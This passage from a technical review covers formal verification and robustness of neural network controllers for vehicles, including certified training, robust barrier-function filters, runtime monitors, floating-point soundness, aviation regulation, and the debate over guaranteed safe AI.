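Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error on the training images. Adversarial training instead lowers the average of

max ℓ(F(x + r), y), over every r with |rᵢ| ≤ ε,

where x is a training image, r the disturbance, y the correct action and ℓ a measure of error. For a linear controller, if ℓ is the distance from the correct action, the maximum equals |F(x) − y| plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Ordinary training cannot distinguish the two-pixel controllers F and G, but this extra term is 100 times larger for F, so adversarial training favours G.

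No such formula exists for a deep network, so adversarial training estimates the maximum with an attack. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the pixels step by step in the direction that raises the error and keeps each change within ε. It may miss the worst disturbance, so the trained network still needs verification. Certified training replaces the attack with an upper bound from a method such as CROWN:

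error found by an attack ≤ true worst-case error ≤ proven bound.

A low bound at an image is already a guarantee for every input in the ball around that image. The drawback is that the network must be easy to bound as well as robust. Interval bounds are loose even for the small network ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x), so certified training with them would penalise a network for errors it cannot make.

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, apply adversarial training followed by verification to a controller that balances a pendulum upright. An unknown disturbance d, up to a tenth of the motor's maximum torque, acts on the pendulum. Alongside the controller they train a storage function V, which assigns each state a number that is never negative. For every state x with V(x) ≤ ρ and every allowed d, the next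 state x′ must satisfy

V(x′) ≤ ρ and V(x′) − V(x) ≤ γ²d² − |e|²,

where e is the deviation from the upright position at rest. The left condition keeps the pendulum inside the region where V is at most ρ. Adding up the right condition over a whole run shows that the squared deviations total at most γ² times the squared disturbances, plus the starting value of V. This is the certificate of robust performance.

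Training penalises violations of the two conditions at random points and at points found by PGD. It also rewards a larger region. Whenever PGD finds no violation for several rounds, the program tries to extend the region. After training, α,β-CROWN searches for the largest ρ it can verify.

The certified region was 78 times larger than with the comparison method, which replaces each nonlinear function with looser quadratic constraints. Most of this gain came from the verifier. With the original controller and the original V, α,β-CROWN certified a region 51 times larger, and training enlarged that region by a factor of 1.5. The whole procedure took 32 minutes, while the comparison method took about two seconds. In a second experiment, where the motor's response could be wrong by up to 25 percent, the region was 10 times larger and the procedure took almost two hours.

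These disturbances affect the motor and the model of the pendulum. The controller still reads the angle and speed exactly, so the certificate doesn't cover a faulty sensor or an altered image.

Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, come closer to certified training. Their program computes a proven outer bound on the reachable set quickly enough to use during training, and in a form that gradient descent can work with. The loss for one run is

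tracking error + λ log(1 + W),

where W is the total width of the bounds over all steps and state variables, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In tests on a flying robot and a robot that pushes objects, this training made the bounds much tighter and performance slightly worse. Long runs remained difficult. For runs five times longer than those in the main tests, 42 percent of the bounds on the flying robot's controller became infinite, and dividing the starting region reduced that to 24 percent.

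Shen and Chou allow for an error in the starting state, but their analysis applies the controller to the true state at each later step, so it doesn't cover camera errors that continue throughout the run. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) provides partly probabilistic guarantees for image-based controllers.

### Barrier functions for uncertain measurements

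Another approach is to accept that measurements are wrong by a bounded amount and choose actions that are safe anyway. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. The action u must satisfy

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second when it is 4 metres away, and at 0.5 when it is 1 metre away. It slows down as it gets closer and never reaches the wall. A safety filter built on this condition replaces the controller's action with the nearest one that satisfies it.

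If the distance reading can be wrong by a metre, the controller must choose an action that satisfies the condition at every distance consistent with the reading. At a reading of 4 metres, the true distance may be only 3, so the speed limit falls to 1.5 metres a second. The robot stops when the reading is 1 metre, although it may be anywhere from 0 to 2 metres from the wall.

Checking every possible state is hard in general. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, check the condition only at the estimated state x̂ and demand a margin:

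ḣ(x̂, u) − ε(a + b|u|) ≥ −αh(x̂).

Here ε is the largest estimation error. The constants a and b are Lipschitz bounds on how fast the condition changes with the state, a for the part that doesn't depend on the action and b for the effect of the action. For the robot and the wall, a is 0.5 and b is 0, which again gives 1.5 metres a second.

A function that works with perfect measurements may fail this stricter test. Even if actions can be arbitrarily large, a suitable one exists at an estimate only if the effect of a unit of action on h exceeds εb, or if the system satisfies the condition by a margin of more than εa when it takes no action. Both requirements can fail for a robot steering around a pole. Steering left takes it away from a pole on its right but towards one on its left. If the pole could be on either side given the measurement, and the robot is moving too fast to stay safe without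 steering, neither direction is safe for every possible state.

Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, using a learned program to estimate its tilt from camera images. The Segway left the safe set under an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside under the robust filter. The theorem did not strictly cover the successful run, for two reasons. The largest estimation error was 0.201, above the filter's assumed maximum of 0.2, and the team had estimated the Lipschitz constants from sampled points instead of proving them.

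Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, avoid the existence problem by adding a term that doesn't depend on the size of the error:

ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ γ₁q + γ₂q²,

where q is the size of the action's effect on h, and the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. If actions are unlimited, a filter of this kind exists whenever an ordinary one does. Small errors leave the original safe set protected, but larger ones leave only an enlarged set protected. For the robot and the wall, q is 1, and a one-metre error in the reading changes the speed command by 0.5 metres a second. With γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2, the formula guarantees only that the robot goes no more than (0.5 − 0.2)²/(4 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.225 metres past the line. An engineer could draw the line that far in front of the wall, but would have to know the size of the error to do so.

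*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise for obstacles that a robot can pass on either side. Its filter takes the worst case over all possible states for the part of the safety condition that doesn't depend on the action, but computes the action's effect only at the estimated state. This lets the robot commit to one side. After the filter chooses an action, a short calculation checks whether the remaining margin also covers the uncertainty about the action's effect. If it does, the action is provably safe. The paper doesn't report how often this check succeeds. A faster version replaces the worst-case calculation with a trained network and has no guarantee.

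The table gives their results for a simulated quadrotor with twelve state variables, from 1,000 runs per filter at a noise level of 0.3.

| Filter | Collisions | Goal not reached in time | Average time to goal | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier | 17.7% | 0% | 4.50 s | 0.47 ms |
| Added term, γ₁ = γ₂ = 0.2 | 15.5% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.51 ms |
| Added term, γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 | 3.8% | 0% | 4.54 s | 0.59 ms |
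| Added term, adjusted during flight | 15.7% | 0% | 4.51 s | 0.54 ms |
| One action for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 4.68 s | 45.28 ms |
| Compromise with worst-case calculation | 0% | 0% | 4.58 s | 2.27 ms |
| Compromise with trained network | 0% | 0% | 4.56 s | 0.57 ms |

The two compromise filters avoided collisions while increasing time to goal by less than 2 percent. But the tests drew the measurement error at random and, as described for a simpler vehicle, held it constant during each run, whereas an attacker could vary it. Zero collisions in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.3 percent.

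### Choosing gains by worst-case safety

Sometimes changing two numbers in the control law is enough. RoVer-CoRe, the method that Lin and colleagues used to analyse the taxiing aircraft with errors in its estimates, can also compare controllers. For each pair of gains (k₁, k₂) in the steering rule −k₁p − k₂θ, it computes

V(k₁, k₂) = the smallest distance to the runway's edge, over all allowed errors and all times,

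and the engineer picks the pair with the largest value. One evaluation takes at most two seconds on a graphics processor, so 400 pairs would take less than a quarter of an hour.

Lin and colleagues found other pairs of gains that are safe at the 99.7 percent error limits, where the original gains fail. Their failure cases suggest why the gains need balancing. If k₂ is too large, an error in the heading makes the aircraft drift while it appears to be aligned. This shifts its resting position by an amount proportional to k₂/k₁. Doubling k₁ halves the shift, but it also makes the aircraft respond more strongly to errors in position and overshoot the centreline. A large enough k₁ sends it off the runway.

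A controller with gains chosen for the worst case may steer less smoothly in normal operation, which V doesn't measure. The result also holds for only one starting state.

Lin and colleagues use the same calculation to decide when the lunar rover should measure more accurately. From each state, they compute how long the rover can safely drive in the dark while its position error grows. The rover switches on its headlights before that time runs out, which uses less energy than leaving them on.

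### GUARDIAN: checking each action while the aircraft moves

Proving robustness in advance means covering every image the camera might deliver, while a filter that runs during operation has to cover only the images close to the one that has just arrived. Rober and colleagues used this idea in GUARDIAN, a filter they built to prevent failures such as the attacked aircraft leaving the runway.

At each step, GUARDIAN receives an image in which each pixel may have changed by up to ε, so the undisturbed image lies in the pixel ball of radius ε around it. CROWN bounds the state estimates the network could produce from images in that ball. The filter then widens these bounds by e, the network's largest error on undisturbed images, so the resulting box B contains the true state.

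The filter also uses a table, computed in advance, of a safety value V for each state. V is at least zero wherever some sequence of actions can keep the aircraft on the runway despite the worst pushes from outside. These states form the set Ω. For a planned action u, the filter computes

Φ(B, u) = the smallest value of V at the next state, over all states in B and all allowed pushes.

If Φ(B, u) is at least zero, the aircraft carries out u. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action with the largest Φ.

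The theorem guarantees that an aircraft that starts in Ω stays in Ω at every later step if two assumptions hold. The first is that V is smooth near the edge of Ω and that, for any convex group of states there, some direction of action makes none of them less safe. Near the left edge of the runway, for example, steering further right helps from every nearby state. An engineer can check this assumption in advance. The second is that ε and e are small enough that, whenever the filter intervenes, the states in B from which some action could be unsafe all fit into one such group. This depends on the image, so the program must check it during operation. The second assumption fails if B stretches from one edge of the runway to the other.

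For the proof to hold, the substitute action only has to be safe from the true state, not from every state in B. The true state is in Ω, so at least one action is safe from there. The filter's action goes as far as possible in the direction that helps every state in B, so it is at least as safe as that action. In the taxiing test, for example, where ε was 0.021, B extended past the edge between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, and the filter commanded the sharpest possible right turn. The aircraft stayed on the runway, as did 100,000 simulated trajectories consistent with the images.

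Each step took about 0.032 seconds on a desktop processor, roughly a third of the 0.1 seconds between steering updates. In another test, a vehicle measured its distance to four beacons, and GUARDIAN's filter intervened more where the beacons' layout made the position easier to falsify. When the noise limit was raised from 0.1 to 0.2 in a one-dimensional test, the filter of Dean and colleagues could no longer find a valid action, while GUARDIAN kept the system safe.

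The method's theorem covers only systems with one control input, or systems that split into such parts. The table of safety values grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the table has a million entries for three variables and 10²⁴ for twelve. The theorem also relies on e, and if engineers estimate e from test images, fog can make the real error larger than their estimate.

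Obstacle avoidance violates the first assumption, because no single steering direction is safe from both sides of an obstacle. When Rober, Jia and How tried GUARDIAN on that task, some runs ended in collisions and many others ran out of time because the filter didn't steer consistently to one side.

### Monitoring the input instead

A simpler safeguard is a monitor that checks whether each new image lies in the region covered by the clean proof and triggers a fallback, such as stopping, if it doesn't. If a generator defines that region, the monitor could use the distance d(x) from the recall measure, which is the Euclidean distance from the image x to the closest generated image. The search for the closest image would now also cover all allowed states.

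Requiring d(x) = 0 would reject almost every real photograph, so the monitor needs a tolerance. The margin condition allows d(x) up to m/L, the controller's margin divided by its Lipschitz constant. But establishing L takes a robust proof, which the monitor was meant to make unnecessary. The guarantee may also fail because the closest generated image may show a different state from the true one.

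Without a proven L, the monitor detects unusual images, which may not be the dangerous ones. On the taxiing aircraft's 128-pixel images, changing each pixel by up to 0.021 shifts the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.24. A typical picture from the taxiing generator differs from the real frame by about 0.46. The generator's best-fitting picture would be closer, but a tolerance that accepts ordinary frames would probably also accept many attacked ones. Fog or a covered lens changes the image much more, so a monitor is more likely to detect it.

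A monitor can also check safety directly. In *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, Wang, Huang and colleagues bound the state estimate under disturbance, much as GUARDIAN does, and then compute which states the system could reach over a short period. This check can warn before the system becomes unsafe, but it doesn't supply a safe action. It also assumes that the estimate is exact when the image is undisturbed, though a known bound on the error for undisturbed images could replace that assumption.

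### Whether a robust guarantee is worth its cost

Robustness can lower performance on clean images because some useful information is easy to falsify. In the earlier example, bends change each of 1,000 pixels by only 0.01, but these changes add up to a reliable signal. If an attacker can change each pixel by 0.005, at least half of the signal remains and the controller can still use it. If the limit is 0.02, the attacker can reverse the signal, so a controller trained for that limit has to ignore these pixels and rely on the rest of the image, even when nobody is attacking. A network that is easier to verify can also be less accurate, like the convolutional one that Akinwande and colleagues substituted in the colour braking problem.

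The robot is more cautious when it allows for a larger error. If it allows for an error of 1 metre, it stops at a reading of 1 metre, and if it allows for 3 metres, it stops at a reading of 3, even if its sensor is nearly perfect. Setting the limit ε too low is worse, because the guarantee then doesn't cover the larger errors that occur. The choice of ε is an assumption about the sensor, the surroundings and any attacker, and can't be derived from the controller.

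Computation limits what a filter can check between decisions. GUARDIAN's time of 0.032 seconds is for images of 128 pixels. The pixel-level checks on SEVIN's larger images took several seconds each, far too long for a car that steers ten times a second. Everett calls this an inherent trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bounds. Plain CROWN would be faster, but its looser bounds would make the filter intervene more often.

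These drawbacks are easiest to justify when a mistake leaves no time to recover or when someone may attack the system. When a car has barely enough room to brake, there is no time for a monitor to detect a problem, and an attacker will look for the rare disturbance that random tests miss. A 2 percent delay, as in the quadrotor tests, is minor compared with the benefit of avoiding collisions.

A clean guarantee with a monitor makes more sense when stopping is safe and the main dangers are large changes, such as fog, for which nobody can state a useful ε. The engineer can then keep the most accurate controller that a verifier can handle on clean images, but can't rely on the monitor to catch small, harmful changes and needs another reason to think they won't occur. A slowly taxiing aircraft can use both safeguards: GUARDIAN handles pixel changes up to ε, and a monitor stops the aircraft when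 the camera no longer shows a recognisable runway.

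## What either guarantee says about a deployed controller

Clean and robust guarantees are both theorems about a mathematical function and a set of inputs. To conclude from one that a real aircraft will stay on a real runway, an engineer needs four premises:

1. A sound verifier has proved the specification for every input in the region X.
2. The inputs that reach the controller in operation lie in X.
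3. The program on board computes the function F that the verifier analysed.
4. The equations of motion describe the real vehicle.

The vehicle is safe for the period the theorem covers if all four are true and the specification describes safe behaviour. If one of the four is false, the vehicle may crash even though the theorem is still true.

A robust guarantee enlarges X, so real photographs are more likely to lie in it, but the verifier has more to prove. A larger X gives no information about the on-board program or the tyres. Suppose a verifier proves that the taxiing aircraft stays on the runway under any pixel change of up to 0.02. If the nose wheel slips on wet tarmac and the aircraft turns half as fast as the equations predict, the proof doesn't apply, even if every image is perfect. Only a proof about single decisions doesn't need the equations of motion.

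Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their braking proofs hold for the system with the surrogate in place of the camera, and that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera. They also trained and tested their world models on simulated frames, so they measured fidelity only to a simulator.

### Statistical coverage of real inputs

An engineer can estimate what share of future photographs will lie in X, but cannot prove that all of them will. Suppose 3,000 independent photographs from normal operation all lie in X. The engineer can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 0.1 percent of such photographs lie outside X, because if 0.1 percent did, about 95 percent of samples this size would include at least one of them. At 30 images a second, 0.1 percent would be almost two images a minute.

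Conformal prediction works in the other direction. The engineer chooses the coverage first and then calculates how large the region must be. For example, take 19 runway photographs that played no part in training the generator, each with the aircraft's true state. For each one, find the generated image for that state that comes closest, and record the largest difference in any pixel. Suppose the highest of the 19 scores is 0.05. Now take one more photograph from the same source. If the 20 photographs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new one has at most a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all the others. With probability at least 95 percent, it therefore lies within 0.05 of a generated image for its true state. For n photographs and a limit set at the k-th smallest score, the rule is

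P(new score ≤ limit) ≥ k/(n + 1).

The rule requires no assumptions about the camera or the quality of the generator. A poor generator produces high scores and a large limit. The engineer can also use the limit to choose which robust guarantee to aim for. If a verifier proves the specification for pixel balls of radius 0.05 around all the generated images, the proof covers the next photograph with probability at least 95 percent. A clean guarantee has a radius of zero, so it covers hardly any real photographs, because hardly any score zero.

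The 95 percent coverage is an average over all the conditions in the sample. If one photograph in 20 shows fog, the rule can still hold even if every foggy photograph exceeds the limit. Higher coverage also requires more photographs, at least 999 for 99.9 percent.

The guarantee holds for a whole trajectory only if every image lies in the region. The braking proof covers 238 decisions, so if 5 percent of images fall outside the region, a run contains about 12 of them on average. The engineer can instead score each run by its worst image. If the limit is set at the highest score among 99 recorded runs, the next run stays within it throughout with probability at least 99 percent. The recorded runs must use the same controller, because its actions determine which images come next.

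The bound weakens when conditions change, because the new photographs are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Suppose the engineer collected the sample in clear weather, and a fifth of the images in service show fog. The 95 percent coverage still holds for the clear images, so overall coverage is at least 0.8 × 95 = 76 percent, but there is no guarantee for the foggy ones. Taking more photographs in clear weather would not help. An attacker can choose images that exceed the limit every time. The share of estimation errors that Lin and colleagues covered in the taxiing study also depends on stable conditions.

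### A racing car, verified and then driven

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested whether a controller's proven behaviour carries over to hardware. They used a one-tenth-scale racing car that drives along a hallway at up to 2.4 metres a second. A lidar, or laser scanner, measures distances to the walls, and a network turns 21 of them into a steering angle. Because the walls are straight, a short formula gives the length of each ray from the car's position and heading, and this formula defines the clean region.

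The team trained twelve such networks by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They then used the verifier Verisig to check whether a car starting anywhere in a 20-centimetre-wide strip stays at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to turn one corner. Verisig proved this for ten networks and reached no answer for the other two. With each network, the team then drove the real car ten times in the original hallway and ten times after covering most of the reflective surfaces.

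| Networks | Runs without a collision, reflective surfaces covered | Runs without a collision, original hallway |
|---|---|---|
| Ten with a proof | 90 of 100 | 64 of 100 |
| Two without a proof | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

If all four premises had held, the networks with a proof would have had no collisions. The test was more lenient than the theorem, because it counted a run as safe if the car passed within 0.3 metres of a wall without touching it. The team attributes the collisions to lidar faults. When a ray strikes a reflective surface, the scanner may receive no echo and report open space where there is a wall. The formula never produces such a scan, so the proof doesn't apply to it. Covering the reflective surfaces reduced these faults but didn't eliminate them.

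Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the real hallway resembles the model. The 90 percent success rate is evidence that the model is accurate, but not that the networks with a proof were better, since the two without one did just as well. In the original hallway, one network without a proof completed eight of its ten runs. Four networks with a proof completed fewer, and one of them hit the wall in all ten.

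Networks that were harder to verify also completed fewer runs in the original hallway, but the training algorithm may explain this better than the difficulty of the proof. Verisig divides the starting strip into pieces and uses smaller ones when its bounds are too loose. The seven networks that needed pieces of 0.5 centimetres completed 52 of 70 runs, while the three that needed pieces of 0.2 centimetres completed 12 of 30. Ivanov and colleagues take the need for small pieces as a sign that a network is sensitive to its inputs. However, all three of those networks came from the older of two training algorithms, and the only network from that algorithm that Verisig verified with the larger pieces completed two of its ten runs.

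A robust guarantee of the usual kind would not have prevented these collisions. More than 90 percent of the rays that returned normally were within 5 centimetres of the formula, but a missing echo can turn a reading of 1 metre into the maximum of 5. If every ray could change by 4 metres, the region would contain almost every possible scan, and no controller could steer safely on all of them. A more suitable region lets a few rays read 5 metres and keeps the rest close to the formula. The team simulated missing echoes by removing five rays at random near the corner. Four networks then completed 24, 51, 75 and 83 percent of their simulated runs. On the real car they had completed 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten, so the simulated fault reproduced the pattern of real failures well. The team could not train a controller that tolerated this fault, so it had none that a verifier could prove safe against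 it.

The model of the car's motion was more accurate, although it ignores sideways slip and assumes a constant throttle. Ivanov and colleagues say that models of this kind work reasonably well below 5 metres a second. The car can reach about 18 metres a second, and a proof using the same equations at that speed would be doubtful however many lidar faults it covered.

### Rounding errors

Verifiers usually analyse a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. The result can therefore depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, working from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 because the format cannot hold 2⁵³ + 1 exactly, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. The result can also depend on the precision, as 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Processors that run many additions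 in parallel may change the order from one run to the next, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same image.

Many verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, which makes their bounds correct for the real-number function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that such bounds may still fail to contain the output of the deployed program. They built test networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of addition, and every verifier they tried wrongly certified at least one of them. Interval bounds do hold for the deployed program if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding, which is feasible on hardware with a fixed order of operations. Szász et al. know of no verifier that is sound when the order varies.

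Szász and colleagues designed their networks to mislead verifiers. In a network trained in good faith, rounding errors are usually tiny. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing the same image classifiers. Rounding shifted the outputs by about a millionth in four of them and by a few ten-thousandths in the fifth. They still found counterexamples to a verifier's robustness proofs in 82 of 320 cases, but only after adjusting the images until the proofs had almost no margin. A proved margin well above the rounding error therefore protects an honestly trained controller. It doesn't protect against a network from an untrusted supplier, because networks like those of Szász and colleagues can deviate from the verified function by any amount.

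*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) accounts for a deployed controller's errors in the proof itself. It treats safety as a game in which the demon chooses the control action and the angel then disturbs it within a stated bound. The bound can cover errors in sensing, computing and carrying out the action. A control strategy is robust if the demon always has an action that keeps the system safe.

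In their simplest example, a robot at distance p from a wall chooses a new speed v once a second. If it can only drive forwards, any speed from 0 to p is safe in exact arithmetic. At the wall, however, the only safe speed is 0, and the slightest upward error causes a collision. Braking earlier doesn't help, because repeated errors can still carry the robot to the wall, so it has to be able to reverse.

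One controller that Teuber and colleagues verify computes

v = 9.5 − 100/(p + 10).

At the wall, this gives −0.5, so the robot backs away. Suppose the sensor reads 0.25 too high, and errors in computing and carrying out the command add another 0.25 to the speed. The controller computes 9.5 − 100/10.25 = −0.256, and the robot moves at −0.006, so it still barely backs away. With 10 in place of 9.5, the controller would be safe in exact arithmetic, but the same errors would drive the robot into the wall.

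The proof also allows cheaper hardware. A 32-bit version of this controller has a rounding error of about 0.000005 and takes 68 processor cycles. Since the proof holds for errors up to 0.25, a program can shorten the numbers to at most 17 bits, which cuts the time to 30 cycles. The larger rounding error then leaves less of the 0.25 for errors in the motor.

The method also exposed a fault in an earlier safety proof for adaptive cruise control. The proved strategy let a car get so close to the one ahead that only braking at exactly the maximum rate would avoid a collision. Teuber and colleagues revised the strategy and verified a network of 256 hidden neurons with errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration. This took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without errors. The guarantee has no time limit, but it relies on the equations for how the cars move, and the network receives distance and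 speed as numbers instead of images.

### What regulators and standards ask for

In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 02 of its machine learning guidance for developers seeking approval. It requires developers to check the trained model's "stability" under expected fluctuations, such as sensor noise, throughout the system's intended operating conditions. They must also check the model's "robustness" in adverse conditions, such as snow and fog. The robustness tests should also include inputs from outside the intended conditions and inputs designed to cause errors.

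This division differs from the one between clean and perturbed inputs because EASA treats sensor noise as part of normal operation, while a clean guarantee excludes it. A clean proof alone would therefore meet neither objective. A pixel-ball proof could support the stability objective if its ε covers the expected noise, but it would provide little assurance about performance in snow.

EASA calls formal methods promising for robustness but says they appear to be "limited to local evaluations", meaning checks around individual inputs. Proofs that use a generator already go beyond such local checks, but they rely on an assumption about the generator.

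The guidance also covers differences between the verified function and the deployed program. Developers must repeat the stability and robustness checks on the version that will run in the aircraft, and assess any differences between the training hardware and the hardware used to verify that version. They must also show that converting the model hasn't damaged its properties, which EASA expects will require specific methods such as formal verification. Developers must also confirm that their test data covers the intended operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds limited guidance on how to define those conditions for the network and trace them to assumptions about the whole system. Without that definition, an engineer cannot judge whether the region covered by a proof is large enough.

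EASA presents Issue 02 as a first set of objectives, not as definitive guidance. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a proposed Issue 03, which it says extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and other techniques. A paper that EASA (2026) presented to aviation authorities in September suggests asking applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is also moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

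The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, from 2023, describes how to choose and apply formal methods to prove robustness properties of neural networks. The engineer still has to decide which disturbances matter for a particular vehicle.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar argument for AI systems in general, including highly autonomous ones. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The verifier supplies the first of the four premises, while the world model must accurately describe both the inputs and the physical system.

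Critics doubt that anyone can produce the world model or the specification for complex settings. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the co-authors, names two critiques as the most substantial: Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. One commenter on the reply asks how anyone could write a model that safely covers all of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting it.

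Another objection, from one critic, is that advocates expect proofs to effectively guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex software in the physical world. Martinez Suñe answers that the position paper doesn't require this, because a specification can limit the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. This makes the aim more realistic, but the probability still has to come from the world model and, like a coverage bound, may no longer hold once conditions change.

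A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls it "risible" to claim that useful sound approximations are feasible. The racing car illustrates the difficulty. A model in which any lidar ray may read 5 metres at any time would be sound but useless, because no controller could steer by such a scan. A model without reflections allowed proofs but left out the fault that caused the collisions. The useful model lies between the two, and the team found it only after watching the car crash. Human behaviour would be far harder to model correctly than that hallway, whose dimensions were known.

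Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on premises that can become false during operation. For example, a monitor that detects missing lidar echoes would show that the proof no longer applies to the car. The same commenter supports monitoring, but wrongly argues that it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

A more sympathetic respondent in that discussion agrees that most of the programme is at an early stage but thinks parts of it are worth keeping, especially for software security. People design the processor and the programming language and can write down the rules for both, so a world model for a program requires much less guesswork than one for a car or a person.
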